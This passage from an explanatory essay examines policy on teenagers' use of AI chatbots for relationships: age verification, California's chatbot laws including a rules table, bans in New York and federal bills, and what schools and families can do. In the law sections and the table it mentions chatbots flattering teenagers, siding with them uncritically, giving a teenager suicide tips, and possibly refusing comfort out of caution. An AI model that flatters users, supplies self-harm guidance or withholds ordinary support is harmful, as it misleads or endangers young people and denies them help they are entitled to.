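The change removed a product that could fill a teenager's evenings, including its romantic role-play. Some users may have gone back to their friends, while others may have moved to another chatbot or lost the only place where they had anyone to role-play with. Researchers could have learned a lot by comparing how much time these teenagers spent with people before and after the change, but no such study seems to have appeared.

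### Whether age checks work

Special rules for teenagers depend on knowing which users are teenagers. The students who met the Arizona State researchers considered age verification ineffective and said it didn't reflect their needs, ASU News reported. A 14-year-old can type in a false birth year, and even checks that worked perfectly wouldn't meet a lonely teenager's need for someone to talk to.

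Supporters of California's new chatbot law answer the first complaint by pointing to another state law, which requires apps to request the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or the app store. A chatbot company then wouldn't have to rely on what a teenager tells it. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a statement from the chatbot law's sponsors, calls this signal privacy-protective, presumably because the company receives an age range rather than a copy of the user's passport. The signal will still be wrong if a teenager borrows a parent's tablet or if someone entered the wrong age when setting up the phone.

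OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the company's system for estimating whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Such a system can catch a teenager who lied about their age, but it can also miss one or mistake an adult for a child.

California also lets companies skip age checks if they give every user the protections meant for children. Children could then no longer avoid the protections by entering a false birthday, but adults would be restricted too, so companies may not want to do this.

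Teenagers probably lie about their age more when they have more to lose by telling the truth. A boy has little reason to claim to be 19 if the teenage version of a chatbot only flatters him less, but he has a very good reason if a law bans him from using the chatbot. Age checks may therefore work best when the rules for teenagers are mild.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) regards age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls work only if parents know about the chatbot, and many don't. A rule limited to documented harms would also not yet cover the harms that worry the Arizona State researchers, because nobody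 has documented them in teenagers.

### What California's laws cover

California's older and weaker chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), still applies in December 2026. It requires companies to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It also requires a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. A girl who spends ten minutes asking for advice about her boyfriend would not see the break reminder, because her conversation would be too short.

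The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. That definition seems to cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. OpenAI apparently thinks so, because its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom about the newer law discussed teenagers' use of ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the chatbot American teenagers use most, so a law that excluded it could miss most of their conversations with chatbots about relationships.

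Newsom signed the newer law, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). The law covers much more than self-harm (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The table lists the rules most relevant to relationships, nearly all of which start on 1 July 2027.

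| Rule for users under 18 | Problem it addresses | Likely weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | Displacement | A teenager can switch to another company's chatbot |
| No push notifications, unless a parent allows them | Displacement | Little effect on a teenager who opens the app out of habit |
| No encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | Displacement | A cautious company might refuse to comfort a teenager who has nobody else |
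| No excessive praise or flattery | Harmful learning | A chatbot can take the user's side without praising them |
| No simulated romantic interest, and no claims to have emotions | Harmful learning and sexual content | Teenagers might lose some ways to rehearse a date |
| No memory between conversations by default, with looser rules from age 16 | Attachment, and so perhaps displacement | A chatbot can't notice that a user keeps making the same accusation |
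| Crisis referrals and, in some cases, notice to a parent | Self-harm | Some teenagers may confide less |

The time limits would affect few teenagers, since most would need far less than two hours a day for advice. Those affected would be the heaviest users, who are most likely to be giving up time with friends. Teenagers who ask an occasional question because they have nobody else would lose little.

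The flattery rule is the part of the law most relevant to the worry about harmful learning, but it leaves a large gap because a chatbot can take a user's side without praising them. For example, it could tell Maya that Leo behaved badly and should apologise first. The law also requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent flattery, and companies will probably disagree about how much praise is excessive.

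Enforcement focuses on more serious harm. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm has to amount to serious emotional distress, which a gradual loss of relationship skills would rarely cause. Companies must assess the risk of severe psychological harm but don't have to find out whether teenagers see their friends less. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, which may include many companion app makers, are exempt from the independent audits until 2032.

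If a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the text lets the company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The company shouldn't notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. This could matter a great deal to a teenager who is afraid of what their parents would do. Lecher's report suggests instead that companies will have to alert parents whenever a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

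Adam's Law deletes the older duties towards known minors, including the break reminders, and sets no later date for this. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, so those duties may end six months before the new limits start.

Newsom had rejected a stricter bill in 2025. In a message quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he objected to protecting children by effectively banning the technology for them. Adam's Law, the compromise, keeps chatbots available to teenagers, including those with little other support, but does less to reduce displacement than a ban might.

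### Bans, federal bills and a lawsuit

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 to ban companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). Despite that headline, the bill still needed the governor's signature at the time. If teenagers obeyed it, such a ban would prevent most displacement by companion chatbots. But it would also take away a tool for rehearsing conversations, and teenagers could still ask ordinary chatbots about a quarrel if the ban didn't cover them.

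The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, which would require companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. In *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* (2026), Figueroa, a doctor who interviews teenagers about AI, argues that the bill doesn't address long-term dependence. Figueroa would rather require chatbots to discourage dependence and encourage users to seek support from other people.

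One of those interviews is a clear example of displacement. A 15-year-old boy had been asking ChatGPT about health symptoms, and Figueroa asked what he would have done without it. "I probably would have asked my mom," he said. "I used to ask her everything." He was using a general-purpose chatbot, so a ban on companion chatbots might not have changed anything. Other teenagers told Figueroa that AI had helped them understand a friend's or parent's point of view and kept arguments from escalating. A broader ban would prevent those uses.

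Several other federal bills deal with the same subject:

- The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). That makes it unusually relevant to displacement.
- A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, as reported in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). It mostly addresses other dangers.

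The House of Representatives passed a package of online safety measures for children on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate made its future uncertain. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, covering addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". None of these federal bills appears to have become law by December 2026.

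Technology companies are also trying to influence the state laws. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they want some of their key products exempted. Exempting general-purpose chatbots would especially weaken a law about relationship advice, because many teenagers ask those chatbots for such advice.

Australia has concentrated on sexual and self-harm content. Blashki reports that the country's online safety regulator sent legal notices to several AI companion companies in October 2025, demanding that they explain how they protect children from such content. New industry codes were due to ban chatbots from having sexual or suicidal discussions with minors. These dangers are serious, but a chatbot could follow the codes and still agree with everything a teenager says about their friends.

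Blashki describes a lawsuit by an American family against a companion company over the suicide of their 14-year-old son, who had been talking intensely with one of its chatbots. The company has since acknowledged that the long-term effects of prolonged use aren't understood well enough. The case could push companies to protect minors more carefully, but it too concerns an acute danger rather than lost practice with people.

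### What schools can do

The Arizona State researchers want schools, communities and policymakers to invest in relationship education, counselling and chances for young people to talk openly about relationships. Unlike limits on chatbots, these measures would take nothing away from teenagers who benefit from AI. Teenagers could take their questions to a counsellor, and a good class could let them practise disagreeing with classmates who can argue back.

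Whether such classes work depends on how schools teach them. A lecture on healthy relationships gives students little practice, and even the specialist social-skills programme described earlier did no better than another programme on its main measures. Counselling is expensive, and a school with one counsellor for hundreds of students can't offer much help late at night. A sensible school might let a chatbot help students prepare for a difficult conversation, then have them practise that conversation with a classmate.

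Some schools ban AI in class, though Laird and colleagues report that school policies are moving towards permitting it. A ban could help in small cases like those the Arizona State students described, where someone asks a chatbot about homework instead of a classmate. In Laird and colleagues' survey, 38% of students said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something, and half felt less connected to their teacher when they used AI in class.

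A classroom ban would do less about personal conversations. Most students who talk to AI for personal reasons don't report using school technology for it, but 31% do so through a device, tool or software that their school provides. This is a good reason for schools to check what their technology allows. The 31% may include students who open ChatGPT on a school laptop, so it doesn't show that schools are providing AI companions. With a ban, many of these students could use their phones instead. Those without a device of their own would lose the most, and some of them may be the teenagers with the least support.

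Laird and colleagues also found that 32% of students who reported many uses of AI at school said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI, compared with 9% of those who reported few or none. This comparison isn't a good argument for banning AI in classrooms. Classroom AI might make chatbots feel more normal as companions, but students who notice AI everywhere at school may also be more likely to notice it among their friends.

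Schools could teach more about the risks at little cost. Only 17% of students had received guidance on the general risks of AI, and 11% of teachers had learned how to respond when a student's AI use seems to harm their well-being. Figueroa points out that most teenagers already know a chatbot isn't human, so a lesson would do better to explain which kinds of advice not to trust. For example, students could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side and see whether it agrees with both.

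### What families can do

California's September package also lets families opt out of school laptops, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Radesky and colleagues suggest that parents use controls to stop children from installing chatbot apps and talk with them regularly about AI's limits and the companies' profit motives. Blocking downloads may work for a 10-year-old, but a 16-year-old can open the same chatbot in a browser, and the three researchers acknowledge that these products are easy to reach.

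They advise doctors to ask teenagers about AI without judgement, including when they think it is OK to use it for "life questions". If a teenager is looking for companionship, they recommend addressing the underlying problem, such as weak social skills or a lack of friends, by helping the teenager find offline activities that match their interests. If the concern is that chatbots replace time with other people, this is more promising than taking the chatbot away, because a girl who joins a theatre group has people to talk to and will inevitably get some practice at disagreeing with them.
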